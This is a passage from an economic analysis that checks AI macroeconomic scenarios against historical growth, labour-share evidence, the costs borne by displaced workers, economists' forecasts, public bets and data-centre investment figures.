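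2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates. Computing and electric light suggest that they won't. Spending could move to messy jobs that AI can only partly do, to services in which people want a human, or to scarce physical inputs such as land.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest enough to produce it. Imas's argument about weak demand bears on the first half of this assumption. The second half would be demanding even in the substantial scenario, which needs extra capital worth nearly half a year's GDP within three and a half years. Britain's railways, a huge investment by the standards of the time, were worth 30 percent of GDP in 1855, 25 years after the first major line opened.
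4. AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value. Jones points out that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its harms, because an attacker needs to damage only one link, such as the financial system.
5. AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively. Earlier inventions also automated parts of research, for example through better scientific instruments, and the long-run growth rate didn't change.

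Moll and Imas's claim that all five assumptions must hold is too strong for a short burst of growth. Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15.4 percent growth even though AI does less than a third of labour's tasks and faster research adds almost nothing. It reaches that rate by assuming rapid adoption and heavy investment and by leaving out demand. The first three assumptions are therefore enough for a year or two of double-digit growth, if no disaster cancels it. The claim is more defensible for sustained growth.

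*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inventions that raise productivity growth only while they spread, such as the light bulb, from technologies whose effects on growth last longer. Once everyone has the light bulb, output per hour stays higher, but growth falls back. AI in Anthropic's model is mostly like the light bulb, because growth slows once AI has taken over much of the cognitive work. For AI to keep growth in double digits, the fifth assumption would probably have to hold as well.

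### Growth has accelerated before

The long record of growth looks very different from the last 150 years. According to *Eureka all day long* (2025), world output grew by about 0.1 percent a year before 1700, 0.5 percent a year from then until 1820, and an average of 2.8 percent a year in the 20th century. Tamay Besiroglu, who argues for rapid growth in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, thinks that acceleration on the scale now under debate is "perhaps actually something of a historical norm".

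These precedents show that large accelerations are possible, but all of them were slow. Even in Britain, where the Industrial Revolution began, annual GDP growth rose from 0.6 percent in 1760–80 to 1.7 percent in 1780–1831 and 2.4 percent in 1831–73, by the estimates Crafts reports. Growth took about 80 years to quadruple, whereas in the extreme scenario US growth rises more than sevenfold in under four years. Britain also started from a very low growth rate, when much of its population still worked on farms. The relevant record for a rich economy in peacetime is the 150 years in which US growth did not accelerate.

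Which period to look at is partly a matter of judgement, which may be why the debate moves so little. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps may disagree more because of their prior beliefs than because of their beliefs about AI. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady growth needs a lot of evidence to expect 15 percent growth, more than someone who starts from 10,000 years of acceleration.

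### Double-digit growth in catch-up and wartime economies

Many countries have grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. Coyle compares the extreme scenario with China's rise over a quarter of a century. China averaged about 10 percent a year in its decades of fast growth, close to the extreme scenario's average between mid-2026 and 2030 but below its final 15.4 percent. Some AI researchers expect 30 percent growth, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* points out that not even catch-up economies have grown that fast.

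China could copy technology that already existed elsewhere and move hundreds of millions of people from farms to factories. It also invested around 40 percent of its GDP in its fastest-growing years, about twice the American share. The US has no richer country to copy, but the analogy partly holds because most American firms use far less AI than is already available and could catch up with the leading firms. That could support several years of fast growth without any new invention, though the investment would still have to be financed.

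The US economy grew by more than 15 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, which shows that a rich economy can physically grow as fast as in the extreme scenario. But in 1940 about one in seven American workers had no job, so factories could hire quickly. The government bought much of the output, told manufacturers what to make and rationed what was left for consumers. When it stopped buying weapons, GDP fell sharply. These conditions don't apply to a rich economy in peacetime. The war also put unemployed people to work, whereas AI in the extreme scenario puts nearly a fifth of cognitive workers out of a job.

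### AI as a new supply of labour

A better argument for fast growth is that AI could replace the labour that limited earlier technologies. An electric motor, for example, still needed someone to run the machine it powered. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, connects this argument to the history of economic growth. For most of history, growth accelerated because higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback ended when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so that output kept rising without producing more workers.

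AI could restore the feedback loop, since a company can turn money into more AI workers by buying chips. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) describe the result as increasing returns to scale. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines produce about twice as much. If some of the new workers also find new ideas, output more than doubles, and the proceeds pay for an even larger increase. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and conclude that none decisively rules out growth about ten times as fast as today's.

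Unlike catch-up or wartime growth, this loop could work in a rich economy in peacetime, because it needs neither another country's technology nor a pool of idle workers. But it has no precedent in such an economy, and last operated in poor farming societies, over centuries. It also needs AI that can replace most kinds of labour, and AI does no physical work in any of Anthropic's scenarios, so the argument is stronger for the years after 2030 than for 2030 itself.

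Its supporters reply that growth could take off well before AI does everything. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in GATE, Epoch AI's model, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. History suggests that the share of tasks automated isn't all that matters. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines have taken over nearly half of all tasks in US private business since 1950, and growth did not speed up, because the change took more than 70 years. The pace of automation matters just as much for AI. If the extreme scenario's 32 percent gain in GDP took ten years instead of three and a half, it would add about 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. Total growth would then be just under 5 percent, which is Moll and Imas's baseline.

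## Labour share and displaced workers in past technological change

Korinek and colleagues write that the four-point fall in the labour share in their substantial scenario is only slightly less than the total fall in the US share over the four decades after 1980. The fall of almost 15 points in their extreme scenario would be about three times that historical US fall.

### The fall since 1980

Neiman and Karabarbounis (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, found that the labour share had declined since the early 1980s in most countries and industries. Anthropic cites this paper for its benchmark, but a paper from 2014 can't cover the four decades after 1980. Its estimate of a global fall of about 5 points since 1975 best fits the benchmark. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, report that estimate alongside larger falls for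 the US.

| Past fall in the labour share | Points | Substantial scenario's fall in comparison | Extreme scenario's fall in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, since 1975 | about 5 | 80% | 3 times |
| US companies outside finance, 1980s to 2010s | 6–7 | 60% | 2.3 times |
| US non-farm business (BLS), 1950s peak to 2010s | about 8 | 50% | 1.9 times |
| Same BLS series, 1950–2001 level to late 2026 | 9 | 40% | 1.6 times |

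By the US measures, the labour share in the substantial scenario falls by roughly half as much as it did in the past, but in less than four years. That is about one point a year, which would still be very fast. The share of US companies' output that went to workers was fairly stable until 2000, so most of the past fall of 6 or 7 points happened in little more than a decade, at around half a point a year. In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls by about four points a year.

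Some economists doubt that the US labour share has fallen to unusual levels, partly because the accounting for software has changed. US statisticians used to treat a company's spending on software as a running cost, like electricity, and subtracted it from output. They now count it as investment, which is part of output. Suppose output is 100 and pay is 60 under the old rule, and companies spend 5 on software. The new rule raises output to 105, and the labour share drops from 60 to 57 percent without anyone's pay changing. Grossman and Oberfield cite a 2020 calculation under the old rule, in which the US share was low but within its range over the past century. Subtracting depreciation from output also makes the fall look less unusual. Measured this way, the share in companies outside finance rose between 1940 and 1980, and the later fall returned it to levels it had reached before. Both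 accounting choices will probably matter more as AI spreads, since companies are buying a lot of software and a lot of computers that wear out quickly.

Economists agree even less about the causes. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* attributes about half of the fall to cheaper investment goods, such as computers, even after allowing for higher profits and changes in workers' skills. Other researchers blame trade with China, the market power of large firms, weaker unions, or an older and better-educated workforce. Grossman and Oberfield conclude that the published explanations add up to many times the actual fall. Most of the studies compare industries, regions or firms, so they miss changes that affect all of them at once, such as changes in interest rates or the general level of wages. Several of the supposed causes may also be effects of the same underlying cause.

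The table compares the effect of AI alone with the effect of all causes combined over several decades. If automation caused only part of the past fall in the labour share, the scenarios are more unusual than the table suggests.

The cheap-computer explanation also fits badly with Anthropic's model, because the model's elasticity of substitution is below one, so cheaper capital alone would raise the labour share. The share falls in the model because AI takes over people's tasks faster than new ones appear, so the more relevant historical question is how often earlier technologies did the same.

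### Displaced tasks and new tasks

Nobody has a count of all the tasks that machines have taken over. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, infer the balance from the labour shares of several dozen US industries:

1. They take the change in each industry's labour share. This leaves out changes in the national share that come from some industries growing and others shrinking.
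2. They subtract the change that movements in wages and the cost of capital would explain, using an elasticity of substitution of 0.8.
3. They attribute the remainder to tasks. If an industry's labour share still fell over a five-year window, they count the fall as displacement by automation. If it rose, they count the rise as reinstatement by new tasks.
4. They add up the industries, giving more weight to those with more workers.

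| Effect on demand for labour, percent a year | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| New tasks | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| New tasks per task automated | about 1 | 0.5 |

Automation was widespread before 1987, but new tasks for workers offset it. After 1987 automation sped up, especially in manufacturing, and new tasks appeared more slowly. Over the next thirty years this imbalance reduced demand for labour by about 10 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked this explanation and found that labour's position worsened more in industries with more robots and routine jobs, and less in those with many new job titles.

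They say they can't fully explain the change, but they think incentives are a more likely cause than inventors running out of good ideas for new kinds of work. US tax law favours buying equipment over employing people, and the big technology companies have built their businesses around automation and small workforces. Government support for research has also declined, which hurts new tasks most because they take longer to produce returns.

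Farming in the 19th century shows how strong the offsetting force can be. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, the labour share in US agriculture fell from 33 to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870, when farming was a third of the economy. But work moved to industry, where the labour share was higher and rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890. As a result, total demand for labour grew.

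Anthropic's modest scenario uses a reinstatement value of 0.5, the ratio for 1987–2017. The values in the other two scenarios, 0.25 and 0, are worse for workers than either postwar period, and no scenario uses the ratio of about 1 from 1947–87. The choice matters a great deal. With everyone employed, the exact equation in the paper by Korinek and colleagues gives these labour shares for 2030:

| New tasks per task automated | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
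|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 58.7% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 60.1% |
| Substantial | 54.4% | 56.1% | 57.8% | 61.1% |
| Extreme | 44.6% | 50.1% | 55.4% | 65.5% |

If new tasks appeared at the 1987–2017 ratio, the labour share would fall by 5 points in the extreme scenario instead of about 15. At the earlier ratio, it would rise in all three scenarios, because people would gain a new task for every one they lost, while automated work took up less and less of total spending.

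The 0.5 ratio of new tasks to automation is probably too low even for 1987–2017. When an industry automates some work and creates other work within the same five years, the estimates include only the difference. If they omit another 0.3 percent a year of both automation and new tasks, automation would be 1.0 percent a year, new tasks 0.65 percent, and the ratio 0.65. Greater market power would also bias the ratio downward, because higher profit margins lower an industry's labour share and would be counted as automation.

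Two reasonable arguments still support low values. First, the postwar ratios are averages over decades, and new tasks may not have time to develop by 2030. The extreme scenario removes 27 percent of labour's tasks, net of new ones, in under four years. Second, AI may be able to do many of the new tasks itself, which a tractor or a welding robot could not. I don't think either argument justifies a value of zero for long, because about half of US employment growth from 1980 to 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed.

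Judged against past technological change, the substantial scenario looks somewhat too pessimistic on this point and the extreme scenario much too pessimistic, unless AI spreads too fast for new kinds of work to keep up.

### Wages and profits in the Industrial Revolution

The usual example of output growing much faster than wages is Britain's Industrial Revolution. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 percent. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Labour's share of income fell from about 60 percent in the late 18th century to about half by the middle of the 19th, while the share going to profits rose from 20 to over 40 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123 percent compared with 90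 percent, and by 1900 the labour share had returned to its late-18th-century level.

In Allen's explanation, the new technology was of little use without a lot of new capital, such as mills, machines and housing in the growing towns. Capital was scarce, so its return rose from about 10 percent a year to over 20 percent. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money for investment came from landlords and capitalists, who saved less than a fifth of their income. It took them until the middle of the century to build enough capital for wages to catch up. Anthropic's model includes the same mechanism through its capital supply elasticity. At the low value of 1, average wages fall below their no-AI path, and Allen's account is a reason to take that value seriously. Modern companies can borrow worldwide, though, so they don't depend on the savings of investors in one country.

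Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, rejects much of this. He calculates that Allen's own sources imply output per worker rose by 39 percent, not 46, and newer estimates of GDP give almost the same figure as his. His more important objection is that the labour share depends on wages relative to the prices of what Britain produced, whereas Allen had data only for wages relative to the cost of living. Manufactured goods such as cloth became much cheaper relative to bread and the other things workers bought, so between 1780 and 1840 wages rose by 44 percent relative to the prices of British output but by only 21 percent relative to the cost of living.

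| Labour share in Britain | About 1800 | 1840s | 1860s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, 2009 | 55.8% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Gregory Clark, 2010 | 57.7% | 64.5% | 65.1% |
| Allen, 2019 | 56.6% | 56.6% | 55.1% |
| Crafts, 2020 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 60.2% |

Crafts collected the other estimates in the table, and they support his view. Even Allen's later work, which uses contemporary tables of social classes, shows hardly any fall in the labour share. Profits did take a much larger share of income, but by Crafts's figures this came at the expense of landowners, whose share dropped from 22 percent in 1770 to under 9 percent in 1860. Crafts does find that the labour share fell before 1800, by about 5 points in thirty years.

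The Industrial Revolution is therefore a poor precedent for the extreme scenario's labour share. Even in Allen's original figures, the labour share fell by 11 points over sixty years. But the dispute also shows that workers can fall behind while their share of income holds up. Between 1770 and 1840, British output per worker rose 44 percent, but the purchasing power of workers' pay rose only 27 percent, probably in part because of rapid population growth. AI could have a similar effect if it makes legal advice and software cheap but leaves rent and food as expensive as before. Anthropic's model has only one final good, so it can't show this effect and may understate how far workers would fall behind.

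### What displaced workers lost

National averages also don't show what happened to particular trades. Handloom weavers did well at first, because spinning machines gave them plenty of cheap yarn. Their pay peaked at 276 pence a week in 1805. Then the power loom spread, and by 1830 they earned 75 pence, the same as in 1770. Crafts reports that their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. The number of lower-middle-class families in England more than doubled over roughly the same period, but older weavers were unlikely to move into clerical jobs.

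In 1993 Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan published a study that used records of individual workers to follow long-serving employees in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their employers shrank sharply in the 1980s. Their long-term losses averaged 25 percent of their earnings a year, compared with similar workers who kept their jobs. The losses were large even for people who found work at similar firms. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found in 2011 that men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over the following two decades if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8 percent. The extreme scenario has unemployment of nearly 12 percent, which is well into the range where they found the larger losses.

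Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent that displaced workers often take, mostly when they change occupation. In the extreme scenario, people who change occupation instead get a large raise, because pay ends up about 50 percent higher outside the cognitive occupations than within them.

The omission is fairly small for the economy as a whole. About 1.8 percent of workers have changed occupation by 2030 in the substantial scenario. If each earned 20 percent less than the model assumes, total labour income would be about 0.4 percent lower, which would erase more than a quarter of labour's gain from AI. In the extreme scenario, about 5 percent of workers have changed occupation, and the same pay cut would turn labour's gain of 0.5 percent into a loss of nearly 1 percent. Almost all of that loss would fall on the workers who changed occupation.

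But the Pennsylvania evidence may be too pessimistic for the substantial scenario. In that scenario, cognitive employment falls by only about 1 percent a year, while about 7.5 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs for unemployment in a normal year. Employers could make the whole reduction by not refilling one in seven of the jobs these workers leave. The burden would then fall mostly on people looking for office work, including new graduates, and less on long-serving staff. In the extreme scenario, the reduction is too large and sudden for that, so mass layoffs would be unavoidable.

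Mass layoffs also hurt the places where they happen. In a 2013 paper, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared US local labour markets that were more and less exposed to Chinese import competition between 1990 and 2007. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment to this competition. The more exposed areas had higher unemployment, lower wages and lower labour force participation, and spending on disability and other benefits rose. In a 2016 review, the three economists found that wages and participation stayed low for at least a decade after the shock began. Estimates of displaced tasks hardly reflect this damage, because Acemoglu and Restrepo find no link between Chinese imports and changes in an industry's task content.

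Anthropic's model has no regions, and nobody in it gives up looking for work, so adjustment looks easier than it was in the towns that lost their factories. Office workers are less concentrated in small towns with one main employer, and a laid-off analyst in Chicago has more kinds of work nearby than a laid-off furniture maker in North Carolina had. But in the substantial scenario, AI displaces about 2.5 percent of workers, or more than 4 million people, in three and a half years, while estimates of the jobs lost to Chinese imports run to about 2 million over more than a decade.

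## Forecasts, bets and investment

Anthropic does not give probabilities for its scenarios, but other researchers have collected forecasts of growth, unemployment and the labour share, and a few people have bet on growth. Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which would make little sense if they expected AI to have as small an effect as in the modest scenario.

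### What economists forecast

The most detailed forecasts come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Answering the questions took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI specialists earned $100 an hour.

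Respondents first forecast the US economy taking everything into account, then again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Rapid progress means AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, outperforms all freelance software engineers and paralegals, and can run robots that help in any home or factory. This assumes more capable AI than Anthropic's extreme scenario, where AI can do 80 percent of cognitive work and no physical work. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent probability, moderate progress 47 percent and slow progress 39 percent.

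The next table compares the economists' median forecasts with Anthropic's scenarios. The scenarios' growth rates are averages for the same five years, calculated from the levels in the paper.

| | Economists, overall | Economists, if AI progress is rapid | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| TFP growth per year, 2025–29 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
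| Fall in labour share by 2030, points | 1.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 14.8 |
| Unemployment in 2030 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The overall forecast is a little above the modest scenario and higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues use for comparison, which range from 1.9 to 2.1 percent. If AI progress is rapid, economists expect something close to the substantial scenario. The extreme scenario's growth is above 6.4 percent, the 90th percentile of their combined forecasts for rapid progress.

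AI specialists and economists hardly differ in their growth forecasts to 2030. If progress is rapid, the specialists expect growth of 3.7 percent a year, far below the double-digit rates that some company leaders have mentioned. The two groups differ more on the late 2040s, for which the specialists expect 5.3 percent and the economists 3.5 percent.

Economists' most common reason for expecting so little growth from such capable AI was that firms take decades to make full use of a new technology. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. But slow adoption can't be the whole explanation. If AI progresses rapidly, economists expect people to use generative AI in 24 percent of working hours by 2030, whereas AI does only 12 percent of labour tasks in the substantial scenario. The two measures aren't the same, but economists seem to expect each use of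 AI to add less than it does in Anthropic's model.

The economists also expect fewer people to work. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent in early 2025. With rapid progress, they expect it to be about 59 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall by 2050 to AI, which would be about 10 million jobs. Anthropic's model has no such effect because its labour force is fixed. This difference helps explain why the economists' rapid case has faster TFP growth than the substantial scenario but slower GDP growth.

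The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic impact mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. But Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement in their survey was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, so a breakthrough in AI would not by itself resolve it.

The survey has weaknesses. Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed it, and the final sample included just two of the well-known economists the organisers had hoped for. The organisers also awarded prizes for good explanations instead of accurate forecasts.

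The 14 percent probability of rapid progress is probably out of date too, because AI agents have improved greatly on the Remote Labor Index since the survey began. But even if economists were certain of rapid progress, their median growth forecast would rise by only 0.8 percentage points.

### Anthropic's survey of the public

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for Korinek and colleagues in August 2026. It asked five questions about AI and jobs but didn't ask for a GDP forecast. The economists converted each person's answers into inputs for their model.

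| Question | Median answer | Input to the model | Modest / substantial / extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many of eight tasks will AI do as well as a professional by 2030? | Six | Affected tasks: 44% | 20 / 30 / 50% |
| On what share of the tasks AI can do will people use it at work? | 40% | Diffusion: 40% | 20 / 40 / 60% |
| How long does a task suited to AI take with AI? | About a third less time | Gain per task: 0.44 | 0.30 / 0.45 / 0.80 |
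| Will AI do each of five tasks alone or with a worker? | About half and half | Automation share: 47% | 50 / 75 / 90% |
| How long will a worker displaced by AI need to find a job in a new occupation? | Eight months | Effectiveness of search outside one's own field: 6.4% | 17 / 8 / 4% |

The eight tasks range from writing routine business emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. For someone who expects AI to manage six of them, the share of affected tasks is 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62 = 44 percent. The 0.95 allows for some cognitive work that people will still do in person, and the 0.62 is the share of cognitive work in the economy.

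The model then calculated a separate economy for each respondent. The median GDP in 2030 is 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. The median labour share is 57.2 percent and the median unemployment rate is 4.6 percent. Respondents' opinions vary a lot, so the GDP gains for the middle half range from 3 to 19 percent.

These results cover only 3,259 people, about 30 percent of the sample. The model requires all five answers for 2030, but Morning Consult randomly asked some respondents about 2027 instead. The model also excludes anyone who was unsure about a whole question, so people who feel unsure about AI are probably underrepresented.

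The survey-based results support the substantial scenario less than their closeness to it suggests. Korinek and colleagues used that scenario's values for everything the survey didn't cover, including new tasks and the supply of capital, in every respondent's forecast. They also used respondents' estimates of time saved as the gain per task in 2030, although the question was about tasks suited to "today's AI".

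The result also depends heavily on the choice of the eight tasks. When asked separately how much of their working time goes to tasks that AI will be able to do by 2030, workers in cognitive occupations gave a median answer of 27 percent, but their answers about the eight tasks imply 71 percent. With all the median answers in the table, the paper's approximate equation gives a GDP gain of about 11 percent before accounting for unemployment. Using 27 percent instead of 71 reduces the gain to about 4 percent, so the same people's views could support a scenario not far above the modest one.

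### A bet on 15 percent growth

Ben Moll agreed to his public bet against very fast growth in August 2026. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), his opponents win if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count.

The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen put up $60,000 on fast growth. Moll and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against it, $200,000 of it from Ho. If p is the probability of fast growth, the bet is fair when

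240,000 × p = 60,000 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 20 percent. The fast-growth side presumably thinks the probability is higher than that, and Moll and Ho think it is lower. The stakes don't show how much higher or lower. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sides with Moll.

GDP per person grows by about 16 percent in the last year of Anthropic's extreme scenario, which would be enough for the fast-growth side to win the bet. That side would also win if such growth arrived up to four years later, so anyone who puts its chance of winning below 20 percent should give the extreme scenario an even lower probability.

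The 20 percent is only a rough guide to what these five people believe. The fast-growth side would be paid in a much richer economy, where an extra dollar would probably matter less to them, so they may want better odds than their beliefs alone would require. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier bet, also at four to one, between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders on whether world output or energy use would grow by 30 percent in a year by 2043. They set the stakes in shares of a stock market fund, so the payout rises with the market, which partly makes up for the time the money is tied up.

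Some people state much higher odds than either bet implies. In Asterisk's debate, Tamay Besiroglu gave a 65 percent chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of tasks. His opponent, the economist Matt Clancy, gave 10 to 20 percent. Both figures are conditional on AI first becoming that capable, so neither is a forecast for 2030.

### What data-centre spending implies

Companies have far more money at stake. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to invest $720–740 billion over the full year.

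Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add Oracle and compare the total with the US economy.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment by the five companies | $155bn | $226bn | $381bn | $755bn | $1,090bn |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Compared with US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

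By comparison, the telecoms boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP. The percentages are approximate because the companies also invest abroad and spend some of the money on things like Amazon's warehouses. Adding Elon Musk's xAI and smaller data-centre companies to the five companies brings the total for 2026 to $843 billion, according to Wachter and Wachter's slides.

Jessica and Jonathan Wachter then ask how much more productive AI would have to become for this investment to pay off:

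1. They assume that the $155 billion invested in 2022 only replaced equipment that had worn out. If a quarter wears out each year, the companies owned 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion of capital.
2. In their model, the amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion to AI's productivity. If productivity rises by a factor B, the companies want 620 × B.
3. They add up the investment for 2024–27, which comes to $2,452 billion. This has to pay for the larger stock and for four years of replacement.
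4. They solve for B, which gives (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75, or about 2.7.

The companies are investing as if AI's productivity had risen 2.7-fold. The AI industry would then grow from about 3 to 8 percent of the economy, raising GDP by about 5 percent by 2030. This GDP gain is between those in Anthropic's modest and substantial scenarios.

How much GDP the investment implies depends on the share of the industry's income that goes to owners of capital. Each dollar of AI capital has to earn about 40 cents a year, 15 as a return and 25 to replace worn-out equipment. Wachter and Wachter assume that capital receives a third of the industry's income, so the industry has to sell three dollars of output for every dollar that goes to capital. If capital received two thirds, which seems at least as plausible for data centres full of expensive chips, the same reasoning would give a GDP gain of a bit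 under 3 percent. But they also hold output in the rest of the economy fixed. If AI saves a law firm more than the firm pays for it, their estimate omits that gain.

Wachter and Wachter also consider one or two further productivity jumps of the same size, which would raise GDP by about 20 or 58 percent. They assume a 50 percent chance of a jump in each of two years because that represents the greatest uncertainty. This implies a 25 percent chance of no further jump, 50 percent of one and 25 percent of two, for an average GDP gain of about 26 percent, not far below the extreme scenario. But investment data support only the first jump. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* likewise treats the 5 percent case as the most useful for decisions and the other two as unlikely extremes.

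Even the first jump shows only what managers seem to believe. Wachter and Wachter point out that telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers needed. AI companies may also be overbuilding because each hopes to win most of the market, and they can't all succeed. If no further jump came, the five companies' investment would eventually fall to about $441 billion a year, some 60 percent below the 2027 estimate. Epoch AI took a more favourable view in 2025, reporting that its GATE model supported much larger investments than companies were making. Companies have roughly doubled their investment since then.

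Moderate interest rates are weak evidence against fast growth. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, which should push rates up. But in Wachter and Wachter's model, uncertainty about AI also makes people save more as a precaution, so safe interest rates rise by only about half a percentage point. Windfall Trust contrasts this with a 2026 paper by Chow and colleagues that finds a large effect.

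### Whether enough capital could be built by 2030

Anthropic's scenarios can also be checked against actual investment, using rough arithmetic that doesn't come from Korinek and colleagues. The capital stock in their model is 3.5 times GDP, or about $117 trillion in 2030 on the no-AI path.

| Needed by 2030, above the no-AI path | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra capital, percent | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
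| Extra capital, in the model's terms | $2.7tn | $16tn | $66tn |
| The same extra capital if it were all computers | $0.8tn | $4.6tn | $19tn |

Total US private fixed investment is about $5.5 trillion a year, and AI companies account for less than a sixth of that. To add $16 trillion in three and a half years, the US would have to increase total investment by more than 80 percent. To add $66 trillion, it would have to more than quadruple it, and both increases look out of reach at first sight.

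The best reply is that the model's capital is an average of offices and roads as well as computers. A dollar of this capital has to earn 11.5 cents a year, while a dollar of AI equipment has to earn about 40 cents. Investors will buy the AI equipment only if it produces correspondingly more, so one dollar of it can replace about $3.50 of the model's capital. This gives the last row of the table.

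That makes the substantial scenario much easier to believe. In their slides, Wachter and Wachter consider two paths for the five companies' investment after 2027. It either stays at $1.1 trillion a year or grows by 50 percent a year, to $2.5 trillion in 2029. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies would own about $2.5 trillion more AI capital in 2030 than in 2022 on the first path, and $4.3 trillion more on the second. The first amount is more than half of what the substantial scenario requires, and the second is nearly all of it. The extreme scenario requires more than four times the second amount.

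These comparisons are somewhat too favourable to the scenarios, because the extra capital couldn't all be computers. In the model, displaced office workers move into jobs such as construction, where they need vehicles and tools. The true requirement is therefore between the last two rows of the table.

Anthropic's model already includes cheaper computing in the gain per task, and its extreme scenario assumes that AI cuts the cost of a task by 55 percent. If a dollar bought twice as much computing in 2030 as it does now, companies could do the same work with half the money, but adding that saving to the scenario would mostly count it twice.

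Foreign investors could provide much of the money. Korinek and colleagues include a version in which world markets supply unlimited capital at a constant return. But in that version, capital in the extreme scenario ends up 82 percent above the no-AI path, or about $96 trillion, so the US would have even more to build. Some of the profits would go abroad, so Americans' income would rise by less than US GDP.

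Money may not be the main constraint. Fitzgerald reports that in October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned investment for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity. If the extreme scenario's extra capital were all computers, replacing worn-out ones would cost almost $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as all US private fixed investment today.

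## What the economic data show so far

In late 2026, the US economy looks fairly normal except for its labour share, which is the lowest on record. No official figure isolates AI's effect, and the three scenarios differ little in their predictions for 2026.

### The latest US figures

| | Latest figure | Change over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | +4.3% at an annual rate (3rd quarter) | +2.3% |
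| Output per hour, non-farm business | +3.6% at an annual rate (3rd quarter) | +2.1% |
| Labour share, non-farm business | 53.0% (3rd quarter) | −0.9 points |
| Unemployment | 4.0% (November) | about −0.5 points |

The yearly changes are the better guide. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows that GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.5, 2.2 and 4.3 percent in the first three quarters of 2026. The average is 2.3 percent, slightly above the 2 percent on Anthropic's no-AI path. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports a running estimate of 2.9 percent for the current quarter.

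The Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year, which is about the average since the 1940s. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the quarterly rate as 3.6 percent. That figure is probably too low, because BLS published it three weeks before the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of GDP growth for the same quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent.

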